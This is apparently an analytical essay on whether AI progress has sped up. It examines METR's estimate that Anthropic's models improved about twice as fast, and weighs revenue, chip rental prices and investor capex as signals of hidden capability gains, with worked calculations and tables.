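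METR's overall judgement is slightly different. It thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. That range is justifiably wider than the statistical interval, which covers only the scatter in scores under one method. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate moved by more than that when METR changed the method.

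Anthropic had already published lower estimates in its system cards, the documents on capabilities and risks that accompany new models.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, from the AECI | 1.9 (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (possibly 1.3 to 3) |

METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer, unreleased models. Both figures come from largely the same scores, so neither independently confirms the other. METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

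METR's researchers had not expected much acceleration, according to thezvi. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These low expectations make it less likely that METR found acceleration just because it expected to.

### How a straight public trend could hide it

The record ECI score has risen at a nearly constant rate since September 2024. One laboratory could still have doubled its pace during that time, because the record reflects only the best model across all laboratories.

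Suppose the leading developer improves by 14 points a year, and a rival seven points behind improves by 28. The rival needs six months to catch up, and until then the record score still rises by 14 points a year. The record rises faster only after the rival takes the lead. Anthropic's year looks somewhat like this. OpenAI, not Anthropic, set most of the year's ECI records up to early September.

Catching up may also be easier than leading, since a follower can copy methods that have already worked elsewhere. METR says that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. For example, if growth in that period was 20% below the company's normal pace, the speed-up over that normal pace was a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.9.

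Unreleased models explain less of the gap than one might expect, because a constant delay before release only postpones when an acceleration appears in public scores. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled in October 2025 and it held each model for two months before release, its public models should have been improving faster since December.

Inconsistent dating can also distort a trend line that combines released and unreleased models. Suppose a developer's scores rise by a steady 12 points a year. If an analyst dates its older models by their release but its newest by the end of training, two months before release, the last 12 points seem to take only ten months, and progress looks 20% faster than it is. How much this affects the 1.9 depends on how METR dated the older models.

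Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which beat the ECI record by about seven points. A large lead would be expected if the company had been improving faster than the public record. But a laboratory that was only catching up might not keep its faster pace once it is in front, so Anthropic's next few models will be better evidence than this one.

### One jump or a continuing acceleration?

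Much of the argument over Anthropic's trend concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026. According to an estimate on Todd's newsletter, the model was about six months of progress ahead of its predecessor on the AECI, after only 2.2 months. According to the same passage, outsiders believed Mythos was on trend on Epoch AI's index. Someone replied that both comparisons used the same AECI scores from Anthropic, so they were not separate measurements.

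The acceleration may have been a single jump from Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its earlier rate. An unusually large model could produce such a jump by making gains that later models would otherwise have made. METR's finding on training compute makes this unlikely to explain the year as a whole, though one training run may still have been larger than usual.

A jump of the reported size is also too small to explain a pace 1.9 times the old one. It added 3.8 months of progress (six minus 2.2), while that pace adds nearly 11 months over a year. With the jump alone, Anthropic would have made about 16 months of progress in 12 months, a speed-up of 1.3 times. A line fitted to scores with a jump in the middle can show a larger speed-up, about 1.5 times, but that is still only the bottom of METR's interval.

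The two accounts also imply different results for later models. After a single jump, the average pace since October 2025 would fall as more ordinary months followed, which would not happen if the acceleration lasted. If a jump in April was worth seven months of progress, Anthropic would have made 16 months of progress in the nine months to July, an average of 1.8 times the old pace. By October 2026 it would have made 19 months of progress in 12, and the average would have dropped to 1.6 times the old pace.

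The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newer models. thezvi argues that the public models alone are still consistent with a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models are not. However, the rise is small compared with the uncertainty, since 1.7 is well inside METR's interval.

One of the unreleased models, Model 2, supports the jump, but it was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. If this is the Model 2 that METR studied, most of the increase in the estimate probably came from Models 3 and 4. The case for a continuing acceleration would then depend heavily on those two models, which finished training between August and October.

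But the AECI may not have captured Model 2's strengths. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it the usual range of skills. A model like that could speed up research without scoring much higher on a general index.

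### What METR ruled out

METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as the cause of the acceleration. That compute could still have kept growing quickly and contributed its usual share of progress.

The logarithmic model shows why METR could be confident about this while unsure about much else. At the industry's usual rates, training compute and software efficiency together grow by 1.48 orders of magnitude a year. Progress at 1.9 times that pace requires 2.81 orders of magnitude a year. If the extra growth had come entirely from training compute, Anthropic would have had to increase its training compute about a hundredfold in a year, which would have been hard to miss in the company's own data.

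If training compute kept growing fivefold, software efficiency had to make up the difference:

| Overall speed-up | Growth in software efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| none | 6-fold |
| 1.3 | 17-fold |
| 1.9 | about 130-fold |
| 3 | about 5,400-fold |

These are industry averages, not Anthropic's figures, and "software efficiency" here covers every source of improvement except training compute, including better training data and better reinforcement learning. Even so, 130-fold is large enough to be a reason to take the lower end of METR's range seriously. Alternatively, each improvement may now add more points to the index score than before, perhaps because Anthropic has concentrated on the kinds of task in the index.

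In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) thought improvements after pretraining were the most likely to speed up. They thought a much faster build-up of physical computing power was unlikely. They put the chance of a threefold acceleration at about 20%, even if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month.

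### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and calls this figure very uncertain. By that estimate, if the overall pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7.

The share has grown over time, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own measure of automation fits this. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction, under human oversight. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It led almost nothing when the acceleration began, so AI must have contributed at that stage mostly by helping people with their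 work. METR's interviewees said this was still the main way it helped in October.

Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

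Even if the 12-fold figure were right, it could be consistent with a much smaller overall effect. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor k and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{1 - p + p/k}$$

With k at 12, AI would need to cover about 45% of the work to make the whole laboratory 1.7 times as fast. With k at 6 and the same share, the laboratory would be 1.6 times as fast. So staff could truthfully report that their productivity had doubled while the laboratory barely sped up. Even if AI did its share instantly, the laboratory would be only 1.8 times as fast, because the other 55% (waiting for experiments to finish, say) would take as long as before. Larger gains would require AI to take over more of the work.

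Kwa, a METR researcher, bases his estimate on the amount of code produced, not on people's opinions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before they had AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what individual researchers achieve. Others at METR disagree.

The disagreement is about how useful the extra code is. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, on projects that each need a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding took no time, they could finish twice as many projects, so they would write at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase means they now write more code relative to their other work. They may have found valuable new uses for code, or they may be writing programs that were not worth writing before. A comment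 on Kwa's argument describes the second case, in which people can test more product ideas easily but find good ones about as often as they used to.

### Money for experiments and agents

METR's finding leaves open some ways spending could have helped. Besides training models, laboratories use computing power to run experiments and AI agents. METR lists experiment compute separately from training compute when it discusses possible bottlenecks, so its statement about training may not cover experiments.

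Experiments could be important, since final training runs use only a small part of research computing. Anthropic shifted computing power towards training, research and internal use, but the shift amounts to only about 0.1 orders of magnitude. Under the logarithmic model, raising the pace to 1.9 times its old level would take an extra 1.33 orders of magnitude every year. A shift this small could explain the speed-up only if additional experiments improved capabilities far more than additional training did.

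Spending on agents is a more likely source of faster progress that public scores do not show. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Agents run on the same kinds of chips as other AI work, so if they speed up research, money buys faster progress even without larger training runs.

It does so only if the agents are good enough. A laboratory could have rented the chips to run thousands of agents in 2024, but agents built on the models of that time would have accomplished little. Better models made the spending worthwhile, and the spending may then have produced still better models. If so, the acceleration cannot be attributed simply to either money or capability.

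Outsiders could learn something from a laboratory's spending on agents, because managers have little reason to multiply it unless the agents do useful work. But they may not see that growth in the laboratory's total spending or its cloud providers' capex, because spending on agents, like early spending on reinforcement learning, can multiply from a small base without changing either total unusually. METR saw Anthropic's records of this spending. If laboratories regularly published such figures, outsiders would learn far more about the pace of research than they would from another increase in Amazon's capex guidance.

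METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or new methods would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this view, which changed several times during the assessment as METR received more detailed information. If METR is right, faster spending was not needed to keep the acceleration going in the short run.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

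METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, and it warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

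The redactions weaken conclusions about the causes of the speed-up more than those about its size, because McCandlish was protecting information about the causes. The 1.9 figure comes with a confidence interval and a named index, and readers can compare it with the estimates in the system cards. The 80% share attributed to AI has much less public support. Readers also have to trust the statement about training compute, though METR would need to have misread the data badly for compute to explain most of the acceleration.

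thezvi takes METR to be hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public report. That may be so, but Infobae reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. METR's own team did not fully agree either. More evidence of this kind would not necessarily have settled the matter.

Like the public indices, the AECI rewards tasks whose results are easy to check. METR accepts that this may exaggerate the improvement, and limits its own conclusion to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could have improved twice as fast at such tasks without improving any faster at deciding which research question to pursue.

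This limitation matters less for AI research than for most other work, because parts of AI research have clearly specified goals, such as making a program run faster. Progress on checkable tasks alone could therefore help a laboratory build its next model. METR understood that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change. In a further report on 20 November, METR said that capabilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

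### Discoveries, and a second laboratory

One way to avoid benchmarks is to count what people discover with the help of AI. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a note METR published in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush use public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate of discovery.

Discoveries have no maximum score, and their value does not depend on which tasks a benchmark designer chose. But the number of discoveries depends on effort as well as ability. A company that runs ten times as many agents to search for software flaws will probably find more flaws, even if the agents are no better. More spending could therefore produce more discoveries without any acceleration in what a single model can do.

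For a second laboratory, the best evidence so far comes from OpenAI, which has published data on its pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how badly it does so:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here N is the number of pieces and p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives that piece a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it one in five has a loss of 1.6. METR reported on 24 November that OpenAI's loss, which METR calls log-perplexity, had fallen several times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. In another version of its summary, METR put the figure at about seven times faster.

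This supports the view that Anthropic is not a special case, without using any benchmark. But it is not a second measurement of the same thing, because a lower loss does not translate directly into useful abilities. The loss also depends on which texts the developer uses to measure it.

The cause may also be different at OpenAI, because METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute only at Anthropic. Spending on larger training runs may therefore have contributed directly to OpenAI's speed-up. Over a short range, loss falls roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. For loss to fall seven times as fast for two months, a training run would have to be six or seven times larger than the one before, which a rich company could pay for. Keeping up that rate for ten months would take a run more than 10,000 times larger, which no company could pay for. Working out how much of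 OpenAI's improvement came from larger runs would require knowing how long the fast period lasted and how much compute was used to train each model.

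## Does revenue show progress that benchmarks miss?

Revenue can show that AI has become more useful in ways that benchmarks miss, but it is a poor guide to how fast capability is improving. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster each year from 2024 to early 2026, partly because Anthropic, which was growing faster, made up an increasing share of the total. By the third quarter of 2026, combined growth had slowed to about its 2025 pace, even though the ECI had kept rising steadily and Anthropic's own index had started rising faster.

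### The case for revenue

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble those in a benchmark, and the score will rise even if the model is no more useful. It is harder to make companies keep paying for a tool that doesn't help them. Todd accepts that price and value can differ, but thinks competition from open-source models makes prices more likely to be too low than too high.

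Revenue also reflects work that benchmarks leave out. The public indices consist mostly of tasks that a computer can check, while customers also pay for research, drafting and analysis that nobody can score automatically. This advantage is limited because much of Anthropic's revenue growth came from Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and the indices already cover programming.

A small gain in reliability can also make a model worth buying. Suppose a job has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 35% of jobs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 90%. Many customers would pay for the second model and not the first, so revenue could jump after a modest rise in a benchmark score. The jump would reflect a gain in usefulness, but it would not mean research had sped up.

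Todd adds up the revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of the company's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a pace that would multiply it by eight in a year. Growth has therefore been accelerating, although his line looks almost straight on a logarithmic chart.

### Run rates and published accounts

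Most revenue figures in the news are run rates, and those reported for the same company can differ widely. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Ten days later, the company put its September figure at about $50 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expects to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. When revenue is growing, an annualized quarterly total should be lower than the latest month's run rate, but that doesn't explain the difference between $50 billion and $70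 billion.

Anthropic's figures are firmer because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. US companies must file a prospectus, called an S-1, before doing this. Its annual accounts must be audited, though its quarterly figures usually aren't. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. It grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier.

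The quarterly figures are much less smooth. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives revenue for the first quarter of 2026, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue for the next two quarters. The 2025 quarterly figures in the table are calculated from published growth rates, including the 1,206% rise over nine months reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

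| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Factor on previous quarter | Annualised factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38bn | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79bn | 2.1 | 19 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04bn | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | 2.3 | 29 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | 2.4 | 36 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | 1.5 | 4.6 |

In the three quarters of 2026, revenue grew 12.6-fold, 14.7-fold and 12.3-fold from the same quarter a year earlier. Those year-over-year rates are high and fairly steady, but growth from one quarter to the next slowed through 2025, surged for six months and then slowed again.

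The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic has historically included the full price of sales made through cloud partners, including the share the partners keep, according to Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable*. Futurum Group warns in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to companies that count only their own share. Anthropic's growth rate isn't distorted as long as the same fraction of its sales goes through partners, but Anthropic gets too much weight in a combined total, which makes the total grow faster when Anthropic is the faster-growing company.

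### How a total can accelerate when no company does

According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year over several years, and Anthropic's grew about tenfold a year. Their combined revenue growth would have accelerated even if both rates had stayed constant. If one company starts with revenue of 20 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.8-fold in the first year and 5.4-fold in the third.

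| Year | Larger company | Smaller company | Total | Growth factor of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 21 | – |
| 1 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 245 | 100 | 345 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 857.5 | 1,000 | 1,857.5 | 5.4 |

The growth factor of the total is an average of the two companies' factors, weighted by their revenue in the previous year:

$$G = w \times 10 + (1 - w) \times 3.5$$

Here w is the smaller company's share, which rises from 5% to 29% by year 2, so the average moves towards ten. If the smaller company could keep growing tenfold forever, the total would eventually grow almost tenfold too. In practice, the smaller company would run out of customers to win.

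This composition effect explains some of the acceleration in Todd's figures. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly $3 for every dollar that Anthropic earned, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. If Anthropic's quarter of the total grew tenfold and OpenAI's share grew 3.5-fold, their combined revenue would grow about 5.1-fold in 2026. Todd's eightfold rate is well above that, so at least one company's growth must have sped up, and Anthropic's quarterly accounts show that Anthropic's did.

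Todd asked what would happen once Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year, which would speed up growth across the whole field, or it could slow to OpenAI's rate because it had no more market share to take. In the third quarter of 2026 the two companies grew at nearly the same rate, Anthropic by 47% and OpenAI by almost 50%. Their combined revenue rose from about $18 billion to about $27 billion. That is 4.8-fold growth when annualised, close to the 4.7-fold growth in 2025. The early surge looks temporary so far, but one quarter is too little data to be sure.

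Revenue summed across companies can still show signs of progress that the record ECI misses, because it includes companies that have not yet taken the lead. Anthropic's sales surged in the first quarter of 2026, months before METR reported that the company's models were improving twice as fast as before. Someone watching its revenue would have had an early reason to look more closely at Anthropic, but not a reliable estimate of its progress.

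### Reading capability from revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published an attempt to link revenue to the ECI. It fitted an exponential curve to the annualised revenue of the leading model developer and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

$$R = R_0 \times 10^{\,\text{ECI}/15}$$

To estimate when AI could do all of a company's programming, the forecasters guessed how much revenue an AI developer would have by then and used the curve to find the matching level of capability. They prefer to model revenue as a function of capability instead of time because this lets them allow for a slowdown in building data centres or for AI that speeds up its own development.

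The same equation can turn revenue growth into a pace of progress. If revenue grows by a factor g in a year, then

$$\text{ECI points per year} = 15 \log_{10} g$$

The equation gives 15 points a year for tenfold annual growth. Todd puts Anthropic's growth in the first three months of 2026 at an annualised 81-fold, which means its run rate tripled in the quarter. The base-10 logarithm of 81 is 1.91, so the equation gives about 29 points a year for that growth.

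This is about twice the ECI's 14 points a year, but the apparent match with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled depends on choosing that one quarter. Futurum Group puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, so it would have been about $27 billion at the end of March. Fortune (2026) reports $47 billion in May, and The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) reports more than $65 billion by the end of July. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives figures for the end of September and the end of October.

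| Period in 2026 | Run rate | Annualised factor | Implied ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $9bn to about $27bn | 81 | 29 |
| April–May | about $27bn to $47bn | 28 | 22 |
| June–July | $47bn to $65bn | 7.0 | 13 |
| August–September | $65bn to $71bn | 1.7 | 3 |
| October | $71bn to $81bn | 4.9 | 10 |
| January–October | $9bn to $81bn | 14 | 17 |

The calculation is unreliable over short periods. It implies that Anthropic's progress slowed by about 90% between the first quarter and late summer, then tripled in October, but nothing in its benchmark scores resembles this. Small errors in the run rate also have a large effect over two months. For example, if the run rate at the end of July was really $68 billion, the pace for August and September falls from 3 points a year to less than 2.

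The ten-month figure of 17 points a year is weak evidence, although it looks more sensible. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year while the ECI rose by about 15 points a year, and dividing one trend by the other gives the AI Futures Project's ratio. As long as revenue keeps growing about tenfold a year, the equation must give about 15 points a year. Any two quantities that grow steadily for a few years would produce a similar match, whether or not one causes the other.

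The ratio also depends on which company's revenue is used. With OpenAI's revenue growing 3.5-fold a year and the ECI rising 14 points a year, a tenfold increase in revenue corresponds to about 26 points. At that ratio, 81-fold growth would correspond to 49 points a year instead of 29.

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect its ratio to hold. It warns that the fit ignores other causes of revenue growth, such as the share of computing power a developer uses to serve customers and the profit it makes on that service. Even with those held constant, it says, the relationship might not be exponential. For its forecasts, it assumes that revenue is now growing only five- to sevenfold a year while the ECI rises 15 points, so a tenfold increase in revenue would go with a rise of roughly 18 to 21 points in the ECI.

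Some of these errors matter little in a forecast several years ahead, because a burst of sales in one quarter is small compared with a thousandfold increase. But they can mislead someone who wants to know whether progress sped up last quarter, because using the equation backwards, to infer capability from revenue, means counting every change in revenue as a change in capability.

### What else moves revenue

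Revenue is price times quantity, and developers often cut prices. OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Terra costs half as much as two other models in its range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If a developer halves its prices and customers use twice as much, revenue stays the same even though the models do twice as much work. Revenue can therefore understate how useful AI has become when prices are falling quickly. It could also overstate how useful AI has become if a developer with little competition raises its prices.

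The supply of computing power also limits sales. Todd doubted that Anthropic could sustain its early 2026 growth because there was not enough of it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company spent an extra $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. If customers are waiting for capacity, revenue rises when new chips arrive, even if the model is unchanged.

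The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion a year later. Costs rose 3.8-fold while revenue rose 14-fold, so revenue per dollar of computing rose about 3.6-fold, from $0.50 to $1.82. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the revenue growth came with higher spending on computing. The other half could reflect better models, but also higher prices, cheaper chips or software that serves more customers on each chip. Revenue per dollar fell to $1.70 in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS, although METR saw no slowdown in Anthropic's research during that period.

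A developer's revenue also depends on how its models compare with its rivals'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to several unpopular models, concerns about how long the company keeps customers' data, and competition from GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that the third quarter is seasonally weak. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Astra received about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, an expense-management company, and Claude Fable about 8%. One developer's revenue growth can therefore slow because the field is advancing quickly. Adding up all developers' revenue removes most of this effect but brings back the composition effect.

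A few large buyers can change one company's growth. Anthropic's five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Khaleej Times reports that Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, wants to use Claude less as it develops its own models. Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint says these customers probably include rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers.

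New products and sales effort have similar effects. OpenAI has started to show advertisements in ChatGPT, which could earn money from the more than 90% of weekly users who don't pay, without any improvement in the model. The share of Anthropic's large customers using both its applications and access to its models rose from about 30% at the end of 2025 to more than half by the third quarter of 2026. Customers might have started using both because the applications improved, or because Anthropic's sales staff persuaded them to.

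Delayed adoption is probably the hardest of these causes to separate from capability. Businesses need time to test a model, approve it and change how their staff work. The Indian Express reports that for every $100 customers spent with Anthropic a year earlier, the same customers now spend about $900. Anthropic's total revenue grew roughly 13-fold over the same period. If the two figures cover the same kinds of revenue, about 70% of the company's revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier.

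Those customers may be spending more because Claude can now do more of their work. They may also be giving thousands of employees a tool that a small team had tested, in which case some of today's revenue reflects models that came out last year. If so, revenue could keep accelerating for a while after capability stopped improving. It could also flatten while models kept improving, because the customers who benefit most had already adopted them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* suggests that demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation. October's $10 billion rise in the run rate is some evidence against that, but a better flagship model can't have caused the rise, because Fable 5.2 didn't come out until November.

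### The price of renting a chip

The rental price of AI chips avoids some of these problems. Developers can run many models on the same chip, so the price doesn't depend on which model is winning customers. The price also responds within weeks, while company accounts appear months later. If AI systems can do more valuable work on each chip, renters should be willing to pay more for it.

Todd considers an extreme case in which an AI system could fully replace an office worker while chips remained scarce. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5, so each costs about 20 cents an hour, compared with about $50 an hour for an office worker in the United States. In Todd's case, companies would bid the rental price up towards the value of the work, so chips would get more expensive even as manufacturers produced more of them.

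Rental prices have historically fallen by about 30% a year because newer chips do more for the same money. Todd reports that they rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. At the usual rate they would have fallen by 11%, so they ended the four months 46% higher than expected. He asks whether this was the start of a trend or a temporary jump caused by new products such as Claude Code.

Anthropic's $5 billion of spending on short-term computing in the third quarter is consistent with a continued shortage of chips, since the company was willing to accept an operating loss to get them quickly. This spending is much weaker evidence of a shortage than a price series, because total spending can rise with the quantity rented even if the price falls.

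Delays in building data centres, or shortages of memory and other components, could also raise the rental price without any change in what AI can do. Better AI methods could even lower the price. If a new model does the same work with half the computing power, customers need fewer chips unless they find enough new work for it. The price rises only if demand outgrows the supply of computing power, and demand can grow because customers are only now adopting older models.

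Laboratories also rent chips with investors' money. If investors expect large profits from AI and give a laboratory another $10 billion, it can bid more for chips before its models have improved. The same optimism would then raise both investment and rental prices, so the two increases would not be independent evidence of faster progress.

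## Do investors know something that the measures do not show?

Some people who commit money to AI probably know things that public scores do not show. But their spending reveals little of what they know, because it would probably have surged even without that knowledge. Share prices and bond yields are even harder to interpret.

### The case for spending as a signal

Managers at AI developers can try models months before release. They see internal scaling results, which show how much better a model gets when the company trains it with more computing power, and they know which customers are waiting for capacity. They also have a strong reason to be right, because their company must pay for a data centre even if nobody needs it. If these managers suddenly spend much more, an outsider might reasonably infer that they have seen something impressive.

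Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. They ask how much more productive AI equipment must have become to justify the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, they owned about $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter then assume that when equipment becomes B times as productive, companies want B times as much of it. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 should therefore be

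$$I = 620 \times \left[\,0.25 + (B - 1) + 3 \times 0.25\,B\,\right]$$

in billions of dollars. The first term replaces the equipment that wears out in the first year, the second expands the stock, and the third replaces what wears out in the other three years. Actual and expected spending adds up to $2,452 billion, which makes B about 2.7.

Nearly half of that total is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for 2027. If the companies only repeated their 2026 spending that year, B would still be 2.4. A bigger weakness is that the calculation measures the improvement managers believe has happened, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, and managers can get caught up in a bubble. Their beliefs don't require private knowledge either. In the model, the jump in productivity happened before 2024, so managers could have formed their beliefs by using GPT-4, like everyone else.

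### Who sees the unreleased models?

Alphabet and Meta develop their own leading models, so the executives who approve their capex can see internal results. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rely more on selling computing power to laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to use seven gigawatts of computing power on Amazon's own chips.

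In these deals, the laboratory knows the most about the models, but the cloud company pays for the data centre. The laboratory signs a contract after seeing its unreleased models, and the cloud company then borrows or spends its own cash to build. If the laboratory was too optimistic and cannot pay, the cloud company is left with the data centre. The cloud company's capex may still reflect the laboratory's private knowledge, but only indirectly, and mixed with the laboratory's ambitions.

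If knowledge of unreleased models drove spending, the companies that build leading models should have raised their spending most. Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each company and get a B of 6.1 for Oracle, 3.6 for Microsoft, 3.1 for Alphabet, 2.5 for Meta and 2.0 for Amazon. Oracle has the highest B although it does not develop leading models, but it started from only $5 billion in 2022, so a few large contracts could produce a high figure. Alphabet accounts for the acceleration in the four cloud companies' capex in 2026, but it set none of that year's ECI records up to early September.

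Seeing a model before release gives a manager a head start of perhaps a few months, but a large data centre takes about two years to build and then has to earn back its cost. To justify building one, a manager has to rely mostly on a forecast, which an early look at the next model improves only a little.

### How much should a surge change one's mind?

A spending surge is evidence of hidden progress only to the extent that it is more likely with hidden progress than without it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is improving faster than public scores show. They think a spending surge would be 90% likely if so, and 70% likely if not. After seeing a surge, they should put the chance of hidden acceleration at

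$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.27}{0.76} \approx 36\%$$

An investment surge is very likely if there is hidden progress, but it is nearly as likely without it, so the surge raises the probability of hidden progress by only six percentage points. If a surge were only 20% likely without hidden progress, that probability would be 66%.

With the original numbers, they would learn more if there were no surge. Only 10% of worlds with hidden progress would lack one, compared with 30% of the others, so the probability of hidden progress would fall from 30% to 12.5%.

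The big cloud companies sell to the same laboratories, buy many of the same chips and watch each other closely, so their four spending surges are much weaker evidence than four independent surges, which would raise the probability to 54%.

### Why spending might surge anyway

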